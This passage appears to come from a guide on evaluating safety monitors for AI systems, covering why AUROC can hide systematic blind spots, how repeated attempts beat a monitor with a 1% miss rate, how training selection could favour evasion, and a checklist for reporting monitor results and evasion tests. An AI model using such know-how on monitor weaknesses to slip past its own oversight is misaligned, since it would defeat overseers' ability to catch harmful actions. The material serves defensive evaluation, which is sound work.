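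AUROC weights each kind of failure by how often it occurs in the test data. Evasion changes those frequencies, because any process that selects for low scores favours the failures that the monitor misses. Two monitors can have the same AUROC even if one misses failures at random and the other misses every failure of one kind. An attacker who discovers that kind can evade the second monitor every time.

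Even random misses add up if someone can keep trying. If a monitor misses 1% of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

The response to an alarm matters as much as the miss rate here. If the first alarm ends the session and blocks the account, the attacker has to start again with a new account after almost every attempt.

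Selection during training could have a similar effect. To measure how well a monitor resists evasion, a team has to let testers try to evade it. The team should give them the monitor's exact formula, count an evasion only if the harmful task still succeeds, and record how many attempts they needed.

### What to report

A reader can judge a monitor from a fairly short list of facts:

- the exact matrix, layers, formula and threshold, and which side of the threshold counts as suspicious
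- who or what labelled the data, and how often a human check agreed
- the AUROC for length alone, for the best simple baseline and for the monitor, before and after length control, with error margins
- which random controls removed the signal and which did not
- results for every dataset and type of failure, including the worst one and any reversal of sign
- the share of failures caught at a stated false-alarm rate, and the number of false alarms expected at the real error rate
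- how the team searched for collisions, and what the closest pairs had in common
- who tried to evade the monitor, what they knew about it and how often they succeeded, or a plain statement that nobody has tried
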